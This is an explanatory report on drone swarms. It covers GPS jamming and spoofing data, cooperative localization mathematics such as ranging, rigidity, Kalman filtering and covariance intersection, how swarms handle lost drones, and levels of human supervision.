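# Drone swarms that share positions and survive losses: how they work, and who controls them

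## What a drone swarm is and why its members share their positions

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that use sensors or radio messages to adjust their behaviour to one another, without a pilot for each. Researchers build swarms to search and map terrain, and armed forces want them for reconnaissance and attack. Swarm robotics, the field behind them, took its early models from insects and flocking birds. Each drone follows a few local rules, such as keeping clear of a neighbour that comes too close, matching the speed and heading of those around it, and moving towards their middle. Together, these small corrections organise the whole group.

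To follow rules like these, a drone needs some estimate of where its neighbours are. The easiest way to provide this is for every drone to work out its own position from satellite signals and broadcast it. When the satellite signal fails, the drones must rely on what they can measure themselves, including their distances to one another.

### What people call a swarm

News reports use "swarm" for arrangements that have little in common. An army may send up fifty drones in an hour, each with an operator who watches its camera feed. The operators do all the coordinating, although the drones look like a swarm from the ground. If a drone fails, its operator tells a colleague, who sends another.

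In a light show, hundreds of drones fly in formation without pilots. A designer computes their paths beforehand, and each drone stores its own timed path and follows it using GPS and a clock. In the simplest shows, the drones don't respond to their neighbours. If one drops out, it leaves a dark spot in the picture, and if the wind pushes one aside, the others keep to their paths even when a collision is coming.

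A swarm in the strict sense is a group whose members react to one another. The US military said this of its Perdix drones, which fighter jets released over California in 2016. One can test for a swarm by pushing one drone aside or removing it and seeing whether the others change what they do. Some groups are only partly swarms. For example, a light show can have collision avoidance added, and one person may steer a leader while twenty followers arrange themselves around it.

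### How a drone finds its position, and how it loses it

GPS is the American satellite positioning system. Russia, China and Europe run their own, and the technical term for all of them is GNSS, but this report uses "GPS" for them all. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its position in orbit. The receiver subtracts the time in the message from the time it arrived, then multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. It must solve for four unknowns (its three coordinates and the error of its own cheap clock), so it needs signals from at least four satellites.

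Satellite navigation is vulnerable because its signals are weak. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, compares the signal to a couple of light bulbs seen from more than 20,000 kilometres away. *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025), a paper from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, reproduces measurements from around the Baltic. Satellite signals arrived at between −160 and −130 dBm, a logarithmic measure of power, and interfering signals at between −120 and −80 dBm. Every ten units is a factor of ten, so the interference was at least ten times as strong as the satellite signals.

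Interference takes two forms, jamming and spoofing. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), defines jamming as deliberate interference that keeps receivers from locking onto the satellites, and spoofing as the broadcast of counterfeit signals that produce a false position or time. A jammed receiver usually reports that it has no position, while a spoofed one reports a wrong position. According to the same ICAO paper, 293 flights between November 2024 and February 2025 broadcast false positions that traced a circle around the Russian city of Rostov. The airlines' trade association, in IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), considers spoofing the greater risk because it is harder to detect than jamming, which crews recognise at once.

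Without satellite navigation, a drone can estimate its position by adding up its own movements. Accelerometers measure changes of speed, gyroscopes measure turns, and a computer combines these measurements into a path. Their errors also add up, which is called drift. If an accelerometer has a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the position error after *t* seconds is half that figure times *t*². This is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Gyroscope errors also cause drift, because they tilt the drone's estimate of "down". If that estimate is off by a tenth of a degree, the computer mistakes a small part of gravity for sideways acceleration.

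Cameras help a good deal, because software can track points on the ground from one image to the next and work out how the drone moved. But each estimate has a small error, and the errors accumulate. A heading error of one degree puts a drone 17 metres off course after a kilometre. A single camera also cannot distinguish a small movement over near ground from a large one over distant ground, so the drone needs another sensor for scale. Smooth water, snow and darkness leave the software with few points to track. A drone can remove much of the accumulated error if it returns to a place it has already passed and recognises it.

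### How common the interference is

IATA has the longest consistent series because it uses data that aircraft record rather than what crews choose to report. Its programme covers more than 300 operators and logged about 1.5 million GPS losses in some 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā desmit mēnešos samazinājies par 27,7%* (2026), published by the Latvian news agency LETA, gives a national count from the country's state air navigation company.

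| Period | GPS losses per 1,000 flights (IATA) | Cases in Latvian airspace (LETA) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 | – |
| 2022 | 30.9 | 26 |
| 2023 | 39.9 | 342 |
| 2024 | 56.1 | 820 |
| 2025 | 57.1 (provisional) | 1,276 |
| January–October 2026 | – | 848 |

The rate of interference doubled between 2021 and 2024, then nearly levelled off in 2025. In Latvia, the count for the first ten months of 2026 was 27.7% lower than for the same months of 2025. Interference has therefore not grown continuously, though it has been severe near its sources. Six states around the Baltic told ICAO that the share of flights affected in their airspace rose from about 7.5% in May 2024 to 27.4% in April 2025, when 41,282 flights were affected. These states were bringing a complaint against Russia, but their figures come from aircraft broadcasts, and the International Telecommunication Union had separately concluded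 that the interference came from Russian territory.

EASA listed 43 flight regions, from Warsaw to Bangkok and Mogadishu, as affected by satellite navigation interference in the week to 25 November 2026. It looks for places where many aircraft at once broadcast a poor rating for their own position, which suggests interference but doesn't prove it. ICAO's *Global Updates on GNSS RFI Matters and Proposal for Discussion* (2026) records that in May 2025 its Asia-Pacific office had gone about a year without receiving an incident report, although IATA's data show trouble in that region around Delhi, Mumbai and Yangon. The US aviation authority has no real-time monitoring and can investigate only after somebody reports an incident, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026).

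All these figures describe crewed aviation. In a joint plan with the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, EASA (2026) stated that aircraft can operate safely without satellite navigation, though they are less resilient. Airliners have high-grade inertial systems, ground beacons, a crew and a controller to ask. A small drone typically has none of these. Baltic News' *International Civil Aviation Organization tells Russia to stop GNSS interference* mentions that interference has made drones in the region uncontrollable, but gives no count. The airliner figures are a poor substitute for a count because drones fly low, where hills can shield them from a distant transmitter, and often close to the fighting, where the transmitters are.

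### What a neighbour can add

Franklin (2026) writes in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* that an airline crew may not know at first whether a fault lies in their own aircraft or in the airspace around it. Drones in a group can compare their positions to detect a fault. If two drones' receivers report the same position but a radio measurement puts the drones forty metres apart, at least one receiver is wrong.

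Measuring the distance between two drones is called ranging. One drone sends a radio pulse, and the other answers after a known delay. The first drone subtracts that delay from the total time, halves the result and multiplies it by the speed of light to get the distance. Light covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a timing error of one nanosecond over the round trip shifts the result by 15 centimetres. In cooperative localization, the drones jointly estimate their positions from these measurements and from the estimates they send one another.

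This directly gives the drones' relative positions, or where they are with respect to each other. For example, the six distances between four drones fix the shape of the group, apart from its mirror image. Those distances stay the same if the whole group moves ten kilometres east or turns around, so the drones need another source for their absolute position, their place on the Earth. That source can be an anchor, which is a drone, beacon or landmark whose absolute position is known well enough to correct the others. A drone that climbs above a ridge and picks up satellite signals may serve as an anchor.

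Drones need only relative position to avoid collisions and hold a formation, but they need absolute position to search a particular field, stay out of an airport's approach path or come home. Without an anchor, sharing can slow the drift of the whole group but cannot stop it, so a formation may keep its shape and still be a kilometre from where its operator thinks it is. Sharing can also do harm, because if the anchor's receiver is spoofed, its false position passes to drones that were working correctly.

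### One search flight, step by step

Suppose six drones are looking for a missing walker in a wooded valley where GPS comes and goes. The search coordinator has drawn the area on a map, and the group has cut it into sixty strips, ten for each drone. (The numbers are invented.)

Each drone reads its accelerometers and gyroscopes many times a second. It also estimates its height from air pressure, tracks the ground with a camera and measures its distance to whichever neighbours it can reach.

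Twice a second, each drone broadcasts a short message with its identity, the time, its estimated position, how uncertain that estimate is, and the strips it has finished. The radios form a mesh network, so drones can pass on messages for each other. If a spur of the hill blocks one drone's signal, it can stay in contact through another drone.

Each drone estimates its position by combining its dead reckoning with the distances to its neighbours and the neighbours' estimates of their own positions, giving more weight to the more certain figures. A neighbour's estimate may already include information that came from the drone itself, and the drone's computer needs some mathematics to avoid counting that information twice.

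*Move.* It flies to the next point on its strip, with a correction if a neighbour is too near.

A swarm also has to notice when a drone is missing. Suppose drone 4 in a group of six stops sending messages. It may have hit a tree, its radio may have failed, or it may be flying normally behind a ridge, and the other five can't tell which from the silence. Engineers call an unannounced loss a silent failure, and the usual remedy is a time limit. With a limit of five seconds, the group treats a drone as lost after ten missed messages. A shorter limit would count drones as lost when they are merely out of contact, while a longer one would leave the gap open and keep the others using an outdated position.

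*Adjust.* The five remaining drones drop drone 4's data, recompute their positions, adjust their spacing and divide up its unfinished strips. Its last message listed six strips as finished. It may have flown half of the seventh, but the others can't check, so all four remaining strips go back into the pool. If the other drones have also finished six each, 24 strips remain for five drones, an average of 4.8 each instead of four. The rest of the search then takes a fifth longer, if the batteries last. If drone 4 was the one with a view of the satellites, the group has also lost its satellite reference for position.

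### Where the computing happens

All of this could run on one computer on the ground. Under such centralized control, the drones send in their measurements and receive instructions. Because the central computer has information from every drone, it can find a better division of the work, and the coordinator can inspect or stop the swarm from one place. But the computer is a single point of failure, and every drone needs a working link to it. Under decentralized control, each drone computes its own actions from local information, so no single loss stops the group. However, two drones with different information may both take over the same strip, the group's behaviour is harder to predict, and an order to stop has to reach every drone. Many designs combine the two, for instance with a ground computer that assigns areas and drones that avoid each other on their own.

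"Decentralized" describes where the calculation takes place, so a decentralized swarm can still be supervised. The coordinator in the example may have set the area, the height and the time of return.

### Autonomous in what?

The phrase "autonomous swarm" can mislead unless it is clear which decisions the machines make. Those decisions fall into at least three areas. In navigation, the drones work out where they are and how to reach the next point without colliding. In dividing tasks, they decide which drone does what, and reassign tasks after a loss. In choosing what to attack, which applies only to weapons, the software selects the person or object to attack. A system's skill in one area doesn't indicate what it can do in the others. For example, a group that flies through a forest without GPS may leave every decision about force to a person. A single drone that navigates badly may still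 be built to pick its own target.

People can supervise each area in one of three ways. They can approve each action before it happens (often called "human in the loop"). They can hold a veto ("on the loop"), so that the system announces or displays what it is about to do and proceeds unless a person stops it. Or they can set the task and the limits beforehand, with no way to intervene in a single action ("out of the loop"). One flight can combine all three. For example, the drones can avoid trees without asking, show the coordinator a new division of the strips for ten seconds before adopting it, and wait for permission before descending towards a possible find.

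If jamming cuts the radio link, a drone that needs human approval does not act, whereas a drone subject only to a human veto goes ahead unless its designers made it hold back when the link fails. Even with a working link, if twenty drones each submit one decision a minute, a single supervisor has three seconds for each, and an approval given that quickly may be little more than a reflex.

The areas also overlap when drones are lost. Suppose a person approves an attack by one armed drone on one vehicle. The drone fails, and the swarm reassigns its task to another, which arrives two minutes later. This is how a resilient swarm should divide tasks, but the person approved the attack based on what was visible at the time, and somebody may since have walked up to the vehicle. People have to decide before the flight whether the approval carries over, because otherwise the software's default behavior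 will determine the answer.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Claims about swarms rest on several kinds of evidence, which differ greatly in what they can show. A mathematical proof holds for every case that meets its assumptions, but these (that messages arrive, that errors are independent) may fail in the air. Researchers can simulate the loss of a thousand drones without destroying any, but only in ways that somebody thought to program. Flight experiments use real radios and batteries in real wind, usually with few drones and in a place the team chose. Studies of operators measure what people notice and decide under controlled conditions, where a mistake harms nobody. Accident investigations can establish causes in detail, but only for the accidents that someone investigates. War reports describe the conditions that matter most to soldiers, but often come from parties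 with a reason to exaggerate or conceal. Legal texts set out what people must do, and other evidence is needed to show whether they comply.

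## Theory: how drones work out their positions from one another

Cooperative localization relies on one kind of measurement, the distance between two drones. A single distance gives no direction, so the neighbour could be anywhere on a circle around the drone, or on a sphere if the heights are unknown too. The theory explains what a group can work out from many such distances, and what it cannot work out no matter how good its radios are. Much of the theory also covers how drones estimate their position errors, because drones that exchange estimates can easily end up greatly underestimating them.

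### Measuring one distance

Two-way ranging, in which a neighbour answers a drone's pulse after a known delay, comes down to one formula:

*d* = *c* × (*T* − *D*) / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, *T* the round-trip time and *D* the reply delay. Over 30 metres, the pulse needs 100 nanoseconds each way. If the reply delay is 300 microseconds, the drone measures a round trip of 300,200 nanoseconds, and only the last 200 depend on the distance.

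The pulse goes both ways because the drones' clocks disagree. With a one-way signal, a disagreement of a microsecond would put the measured distance off by 300 metres. In the two-way exchange, each drone only times an interval on its own clock, so the clocks can show different times, but a difference in their speeds still causes an error. If the speeds differ by ten parts in a million, the reply delay of 300 microseconds is wrong by three nanoseconds, which shifts the measured distance by 45 centimetres. A further message lets the drones compare their clock speeds and remove most of this error.

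Obstacles cause a different kind of error. When a tree or a wall blocks the direct path, the pulse may arrive by a reflection, and the measured distance comes out too long. Goudar and Schoellig (2026), in *Decentralized and Fully Onboard*, who flew three small drones with such radios, name blocked sight lines as a cause of outliers and biased measurements. The basic theory leaves this out and writes the measured range between drones *i* and *j* as

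*r*ᵢⱼ = ‖*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ‖ + *η*

The bars stand for the straight-line distance between the two positions, and *η* is a random error that averages zero and has a typical size of *σ*. Some models let *σ* grow with distance. *Localization-Uncertainty-Aware UAV Swarm Search for GNSS-Denied Maritime Surveillance* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which, at a reference distance, the error is twice its close-range value and half of the measurements fail.

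### How many distances fix a shape

Suppose the ranges are perfect. Six drones at the same height have twelve coordinates between them. Their distances do not change when the whole group moves north or east or turns, so the distances cannot determine three of those twelve numbers. The other nine describe the group's shape, and determining them takes at least nine distances. For *n* drones in the plane, the minimum is 2*n* − 3. In space, each drone has three coordinates, and the group can move in three directions and turn about three axes, so the minimum is 3*n* − 6.

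| Drones | Possible pairs | Minimum ranges, plane | Minimum ranges, space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 20 | 190 | 37 | 54 |

The number of distance measurements needed grows much more slowly than the number of pairs, so most pairs in a large group never need to measure the distance between them. The planar count is useful even for drones flying at different heights, because they can usually get their heights from air pressure.

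A group of drones is rigid if the measured distances between them fix its shape, so it cannot flex. Four drones in a square with only the four sides measured are not rigid, because the square can lean into a diamond while every side keeps its length. Also measuring a diagonal prevents this.

A group with enough ranges can still fail to be rigid if they connect the wrong pairs of drones. Suppose six drones in the plane have exactly nine ranges, and six of these connect the same four drones. Those four need only five, so one range is redundant. That leaves three ranges for the other two drones, which need four, so part of the group can move relative to the rest. Laman's theorem gives an exact test. A group of *n* drones in the plane is rigid exactly when it has a set of 2*n* − 3 ranges in which no subset of *m* ≥ 2 drones has more than 2*m* − 3 ranges among its own members. The theorem holds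 for drones in general positions and can fail for special arrangements, such as a straight line.

The theorem is older than drones. *A Theory of Network Localization* (Aspnes, Eren and colleagues, 2006) applied it and related results to networks of radio devices that measure their distances to one another. Aspnes and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had a comparably complete rule for three dimensions.

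Even a rigid group can have more than one possible shape. Suppose drone B is 100 metres east of drone A. Drone C is 70 metres east and 60 metres north of A, and drone D is 30 metres east and 60 metres south of A. Every pair except C and D has measured the distance between them. These five distances are the minimum needed to make the group rigid. But D could also be 60 metres north of the line from A to B, where its distances to A and B would be the same. C and D are actually 126 metres apart, but in the false arrangement they are 40 metres apart. A collision-avoidance program that used the false arrangement would steer them apart unnecessarily. If they were really 40 metres apart and the program used the 126-metre arrangement, it would miss a real danger.

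The sixth range would settle the shape. In general, distances determine a unique shape (apart from sliding, turning and mirroring the whole) if the group is "globally rigid". Aspnes and colleagues give the exact conditions for four or more drones in the plane. The group must stay rigid when any single range is removed, and its network of ranges must stay connected when any two drones are removed. Four or more drones therefore always need more than 2*n* − 3 ranges for a unique shape, because a group with only that minimum stops being rigid when it loses any range.

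A designer can guarantee a unique shape by starting with three drones that have measured all their mutual distances, then adding the others one at a time, each with ranges to three drones already in the group that do not lie on one line. This takes 3*n* − 6 ranges in the plane, or twelve for six drones, which is three more than the minimum. But the calculation is quick, because each added drone's position follows directly from three known ones. Randomly scattered drones will very probably have this structure if they are dense enough or their radios reach far enough.

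Measured ranges contain errors, so a shape that is rigid in theory can still be poorly determined. If three drones fly in a row, 100 metres apart, and the middle one moves five metres sideways, its distance to each neighbour grows by only 12.5 centimetres. That is less than the 15 centimetres that a timing error of one nanosecond produces. A group flying in a line can therefore measure its length very well but can barely tell how straight the line is.

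### What no set of distances can reveal

Even perfect measurements of every distance between the drones do not determine the group's position, its orientation, or which of two mirror-image layouts is correct. Control engineers call these quantities unobservable, because no amount of data from sensors that measure only distance will reveal them. *Subframework-Based Rigidity Control in Multirobot Networks* (2021), which has each robot correct its position from measured distances to its neighbours, states that a filter using only distances will not correctly estimate the group's position and orientation.

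Other sensors can supply some of the information that distances alone do not. If a drone flies ten metres north by its compass while its neighbour hovers, and the distance between them shrinks by ten metres, the neighbour must lie to the north. Several such movements in different directions reveal the orientation of the whole formation and rule out the mirror image.

This only works if the drones move relative to one another. When they fly in formation, all in the same direction at the same speed, the distances between them stay constant and give no information about direction. Goudar and Schoellig note this weakness in an earlier method based on ranges and inertial sensors, and other methods have drones fly special manoeuvres to avoid it. A camera that tracks the ground also helps, because it lets each drone keep track of direction from a known starting value, though with some drift.

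Drones need information from outside the group to detect that the whole group has shifted sideways. A compass and the drones' own movements cannot reveal this.

### Weighing a drone's own motion against its ranges

Real drones have to combine imperfect ranges with imperfect estimates of their own motion, so they attach a measure of uncertainty to each estimate. This is usually the variance, the average squared error. Its square root is the typical error, so a variance of 100 m² means an error of about ten metres.

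The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which alternates between two steps. In the prediction step, the drone adds its measured movement to its last position estimate and raises the estimate's variance, because the movement measurement has some error. In the update step, it compares a newly measured distance with the distance it expected and corrects its position estimate by a fraction of the difference.

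The simplest case is two drones on a straight line. The first has a variance of 100 m² and puts itself at 1,000 metres. Its neighbour, with a variance of 4 m², puts itself at 940 metres. The expected distance is therefore 60 metres, but the radios measure 52, with a variance of 0.01 m². The filter multiplies the difference of eight metres by the gain

*K* = 100 / (100 + 4 + 0.01) = 0.96

and moves the first drone back by 7.7 metres. The correction is nearly complete because the drone's own estimate was so much worse than its neighbour's. Its new variance is (1 − *K*) × 100, or about 3.86 m², so its typical error falls from ten metres to just under two.

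Away from the line, the variance becomes a covariance matrix *P*. This is a small table of numbers that describes an ellipse around the estimated position, long in the directions where the drone is unsure and short where it is not. If *u* is the direction from the neighbour to the drone, as an arrow of length one, the gain is

*K* = *P*ᵢ*u* / (*u*ᵀ*P*ᵢ*u* + *u*ᵀ*P*ⱼ*u* + *σ*²)

The denominator is the sum of the drone's uncertainty along the line to its neighbour, the neighbour's uncertainty along that line, and the ranging error. These are the same three terms as in the example. The formula assumes that the two drones' errors are independent, which becomes important later.

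A range measurement improves a drone's position estimate mainly along the line between the two drones. If a drone's position is uncertain by ten metres in every direction, a range to a well-located neighbour due east will correct its east–west position but leave it uncertain by ten metres north–south. Reducing that uncertainty takes another neighbour to the north or south. The formula also calculates *u* from the estimated positions, so it works well only when the position errors are small compared with the distance between the drones. If the drones are close together and their estimates have drifted for a long time, the formula may shift a drone's estimated position in the wrong direction.

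Roumeliotis and Bekey (2002), in *Distributed multirobot localization*, extended the filter to whole groups. They began with a single Kalman filter that estimates all the robots' positions together, then showed that its equations split into smaller filters, one for each robot. Each robot processes its own motion data and exchanges information only when robots measure one another. They applied the method to three robots and reported better accuracy.

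The joint filter also records how each drone's error is related to every other's. After the update above, the first drone's estimated position depends almost entirely on its neighbour's, so if the neighbour's estimate is two metres too far east, the first drone's probably is as well. Because the filter records this relationship, a later correction to one drone's position also corrects the other's by the right amount. The filter has to track every pair of drones, which means 15 pairs for six drones and 4,950 for a hundred, and a range measurement between any two drones can change the entries for all the rest.

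### The same problem as a graph

One can also treat localization as a single large fitting problem. Draw a point for each drone at each moment. Connect a drone's successive points with its measured movements, and connect different drones' points with their ranges. This picture is called a factor graph. The computer then searches for the positions that agree best with all the measurements at once, by making this sum as small as possible:

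*J* = Σ (starting-position mismatch)² / variance + Σ (movement mismatch)² / variance + Σ (range mismatch)² / *σ*²

The method is weighted least squares. Squaring makes large mismatches expensive, and dividing by the variance gives precise measurements more influence.

Suppose drone A estimates that it is at 100 metres on a line, with a variance of 4 m², and drone B estimates that it is at 160 metres, with a variance of 16 m². A nearly perfect range measurement shows that they are 50 metres apart, so the two estimates must move 10 metres closer together. The sum of the squared corrections, each divided by its variance, is smallest with A at 102 metres and B at 152. A's estimate moves two metres and B's moves eight, in proportion to their variances.

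For measurements like these, a filter gives the same answer. The two methods differ when distances run in all directions, because both then have to approximate curved relationships with straight ones. A filter approximates only once, while a graph method can recompute earlier positions and approximate again from a better starting point. This makes the graph method more accurate, but it takes more computing and needs a reasonable first guess. Otherwise, the search may settle on a folded shape like the one with drone D in its false position.

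Goudar and Schoellig divide this work among the drones. In their sum, only the range terms involve more than one drone, so each drone can adjust its own recent positions while treating its neighbours' latest estimates as fixed. Each drone then sends out its result without waiting for the others. It adds a neighbour's position uncertainty to the ranging error, so ranges to neighbours with more uncertain positions get less weight. It also condenses measurements older than a set window into a summary, which keeps the problem from growing throughout the flight.

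### What pooling does to drift

Suppose four drones without satellite signals have each drifted independently by about 20 metres. They can tell which way is north and measure their relative positions perfectly. Along the east–west direction, their errors are +30, −14, +22 and −2 metres. By sharing data, they can calculate the exact differences between these errors, such as the 44 metres between the first two and the 24 metres between the last two, but not the part that all four have in common. The best they can do is assume that the errors average zero and shift all four positions accordingly. Since the errors actually average +9 metres, all four drones end up nine metres too far east.

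If such errors are independent, the variance of their average is the single-drone variance divided by the number of drones. For four drones, that is 400 / 4 = 100 m², so the typical error falls from 20 metres to ten. Not every drone gains in a given case. The one that was only two metres off is now nine metres off, but no one could have known in advance that its error was small.

The pooled error keeps growing as well. Mourikis and Roumeliotis, in *Performance Analysis of Multirobot Cooperative Localization*, worked out how fast. If drone *i* on its own adds *q*ᵢ to its variance at each time step, then in the long run the upper bound they derived for the group grows by *q*, where

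1/*q* = 1/*q*₁ + 1/*q*₂ + … + 1/*q*ₙ

Electrical resistors in parallel follow the same formula. Measured in variance, four equal drones together drift at a quarter of the rate of one alone. If one drone has a rate of 1 and three cheaper ones each have a rate of 16, the group's rate is 0.84. The cheaper drones' rate falls about nineteenfold, and the better drone's falls by 16%. It can therefore make sense to give one drone an expensive inertial sensor and the others cheaper ones.

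This rate does not depend on how precisely the robots measure one another or on how many pairs do so, as long as the network connects them all. More precise ranging improves the relative positions and lowers the error by a fixed amount, but the error in the group's overall position still grows at the same rate. If some measurements stop and later resume, the loss of accuracy is temporary.

These results hold for robots in a plane that measure direction as well as distance, know their headings to within a fixed error, and can all communicate. The drift model is also optimistic, because it assumes fresh random errors at each step, so the typical error only doubles when the time quadruples. With a constant accelerometer error, the position error quadruples when the time doubles. If that error is 0.01 metres per second squared, as in the previous section, a drone that may stray no more than 100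 metres could fly on its own for 141 seconds. Four drones with independent errors of this size would halve the position error by pooling, and could fly for 200 seconds, about a minute longer.

Drift errors are not always independent, either. Drones from one production batch may share a calibration error, and drones that use downward-facing cameras to measure their speed over the same moving waves will all be wrong in the same direction. If the correlation between any two drones' errors is 0.5, pooling the estimates of four drones with errors of 20 metres reduces the error to 15.8 metres, compared with 10 metres if the errors were independent. Adding more drones cannot reduce it below 14.1 metres.

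### Anchors, and the chains that lead away from them

An anchor stops the shared drift by supplying position information from outside the swarm. If one of the four drones climbs above a ridge and gets a satellite fix good to two metres, the shared error of all four drops from ten metres to about two. Mourikis and Roumeliotis proved that one robot with access to its absolute position is enough to keep every robot's error within a fixed limit indefinitely, provided that measurements link it to the rest. The size of that limit depends on the pattern of measurements, which determines how well the anchor's information spreads. The pattern has no effect on the rate of drift when there is no anchor.

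One anchor is enough only because their robots know directions. With distances alone, the group can still rotate around a single anchor. In the plane, a second anchor stops the rotation but still allows a mirror image across the line through the two anchors. A third anchor off that line rules out the mirror image. In three dimensions, the same reasoning shows that four anchors are needed, not all in one plane. Aspnes and colleagues proved that with this many anchors, each drone has exactly one possible position if and only if the network is globally rigid. They count the distances between anchors as measured, because these can be calculated from the anchors' known positions.

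Drones outside an anchor's radio range can still use it through other drones. In the maritime search that Yang and colleagues consider, drones near the coast find their position from landmarks, and those further out find theirs from the drones behind them. Each link adds its ranging error to the error of the drone before it. Along a straight line, the variances add, so after 16 links with a typical error of 15 centimetres each, the last drone has a typical error of 60 centimetres.

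A swarm could use fewer, longer links, but range measurements get noisier with distance. Under the noise model described earlier, spanning three times the reference distance with one link gives ten times the close-range error. Covering the same distance with three links reduces the error to 3.5 times the close-range figure, and five links reduce it to 3.0 times, but with ten links it rises again to 3.4 times.

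In two dimensions the errors grow faster, because the drones also have to pass direction along the chain. Suppose a drone is 1,000 metres offshore and measures its distance to two anchors 100 metres apart on the beach. The two ranges give its distance from the beach to within centimetres. Its position along the beach depends on the small difference between them, so an error of ten centimetres in each range becomes an error of 1.4 metres. Drones that take their direction from this one magnify its error, even if every later range is perfect. Widely spaced anchors reduce these errors, as does a second set of anchors at the far end of the chain.

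### Counting the same information twice

All these calculations depend on correct uncertainties, and drones that exchange estimates can easily get them wrong. Take the two drones on the line again. The first began with a variance of 100 m². Its neighbour's position (4 m²) plus the range (0.01 m²) gave it a second estimate of where it was, with a variance of 4.01 m². For independent estimates, one adds the reciprocals of the variances:

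1 / (1/100 + 1/4.01) = 3.86 m²

Half a second later, the neighbour broadcasts again. It has learned nothing new, and its error is the same as before. But if the first drone treats the message as fresh evidence, its computer calculates

1 / (1/3.86 + 1/4.01) = 1.97 m²

The calculated variance has halved, although the drone has no new information about where it is. The true variance is a little worse, about 3.89 m², because the repetition gave the neighbour's estimate too much weight. After ten such messages, the calculated error would be 63 centimetres, but the true error would still be about two metres.

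Numbering messages lets a drone discard repeats, but not information that comes back in altered form. Suppose the first drone, whose variance is now 3.86 m², broadcasts its improved position. The neighbour, whose own variance is 4 m², treats this as an independent estimate with a variance of 3.87 m², ranging error included. It too arrives at 1.97 m², even though the message consisted almost entirely of its own earlier estimate. Engineers call this double counting data incest. The source of information is hard to trace in a mesh network, because messages travel by several routes and each drone blends what it receives before passing it on.

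A drone that underestimates its error will also reject information that could correct it. Filters commonly discard measurements that differ from the expected value by more than three times the combined uncertainty, assuming they are faulty. Suppose the drone with the calculated error of 63 centimetres gets a satellite fix, good to one metre, that puts it four metres from where it expected to be. Three times the combined uncertainty is about 3.5 metres, so the drone discards the fix. With the correct uncertainty, the limit would have been 6.7 metres and the drone would have accepted the fix. A drone that underestimates its error may also leave smaller safety margins between itself and its neighbours.

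Many practical systems take the risk of treating the robots' errors as unrelated. *Robust Cooperative Localization in Featureless Environments* (2026) compares several methods, and the one it calls standard makes this assumption, which sharply shrinks the calculated uncertainty and can make overconfidence worse. The joint filter of Roumeliotis and Bekey avoids the problem by recording how the errors are related, but it needs a complete record, which drones often cannot keep when they lose messages or when the group splits up and meets again.

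### Covariance intersection

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a way around this in 1997. Their method, covariance intersection, does not try to find out how two estimates are related. It combines them in a way that is safe for every possible relationship. If the estimates are *x*₁ and *x*₂, with covariance matrices *P*₁ and *P*₂, the result is

*P*⁻¹ = *ω* *P*₁⁻¹ + (1 − *ω*) *P*₂⁻¹

*x* = *P* [*ω* *P*₁⁻¹ *x*₁ + (1 − *ω*) *P*₂⁻¹ *x*₂]

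where *ω* is a number between zero and one. The computer usually chooses the *ω* that makes the total variance smallest. The ordinary formula for independent estimates looks the same without the two weights. Since the weights add up to one, two copies of the same information count as one copy.

On the line, with variances of 100 and 4.01 m², the best choice is *ω* = 0. The drone replaces its own estimate with the one that came through its neighbour, which gives it a variance of 4.01 m². However often the neighbour sends the same estimate again, the calculation combines 4.01 with 4.01 and returns 4.01.

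Covariance intersection gives a slightly larger variance here, 4.01 instead of 3.86 m². The difference is greatest when the two estimates are equally good and actually independent. Two independent estimates with a variance of 4 m² each should combine to 2 m², but covariance intersection gives 4 m², no better than one drone's estimate alone. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) shows a two-dimensional case where the resulting covariance is also twice the optimal one. Doubling the variance makes the stated error about 41% larger.

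Covariance intersection does much better when the two estimates are uncertain in different directions. Suppose one has an error of ten metres north–south and one metre east–west, and the other has the reverse. The combined estimate has an error of 1.4 metres in both directions, compared with one metre if the two were known to be independent. Ranges to neighbours on different sides complement each other in this way, so a well-spread group loses less accuracy than the one-dimensional example suggests.

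When a drone combines two estimates without knowing how they are related, no other rule can be as safe as covariance intersection and more precise. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection gives the tightest possible bound in this case, though not necessarily when a drone combines three or more estimates at once.

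However, drones often know that part of the error is independent. Each range measurement has a new error, even when the neighbour's position estimate contains information the drone has already used. A variant called split covariance intersection separates the independent error from the error that may be shared, and applies the cautious rule only to the latter. Yang and colleagues use it for their chain of drones. When the neighbour is an anchor whose position is known exactly, there is no shared error, and the method becomes the ordinary Kalman update with no loss of precision.

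Forsling and colleagues state that this guarantee holds only if the input estimates are also safe, meaning that none of them understates its own error. A drone with a spoofed receiver breaks this condition. It may broadcast a position that is 500 metres wrong with a stated variance of 4 m², and covariance intersection will give it more weight than an estimate that correctly states a variance of 100 m², because the false variance is smaller.

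## Theory: when a group can lose a drone and carry on

A group that loses a drone has to detect the loss, discard stale data, restore its radio links, restore its formation and divide up the unfinished work. Each step depends on the ones before it. For example, if the radio network has split in two, the drones can't all agree on a new formation, and if they still treat the lost drone's tasks as taken, those tasks will be left undone.

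### How long to wait

As in the search example, the survivors can't tell from silence whether a drone has crashed, flown out of range or been jammed. Another drone should take over its work if it has crashed, but if it is out of range or jammed, it is probably still flying, and a replacement would repeat its work and might collide with it. A cautious group therefore reassigns the work but avoids everywhere the silent drone could be. If that drone flies at ten metres per second, the area to avoid is a circle with a radius of 50 metres after five seconds and 300 metres after thirty.

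A drone that receives no signals from the others can't tell whether its own radio has failed or they have all crashed.

Suppose each drone broadcasts twice a second, and each message gets lost with probability *q*, independently of the others. If the group waits for *m* missed messages, a false alarm begins with probability (1 − *q*)*q*ᵐ at each message. Over an hour, one link between two drones then produces this many false alarms on average:

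| Waiting time | 30% of messages lost | 50% of messages lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 41 | 225 |
| 5 seconds | 0.03 | 3.5 |
| 10 seconds | almost none | 0.003 |

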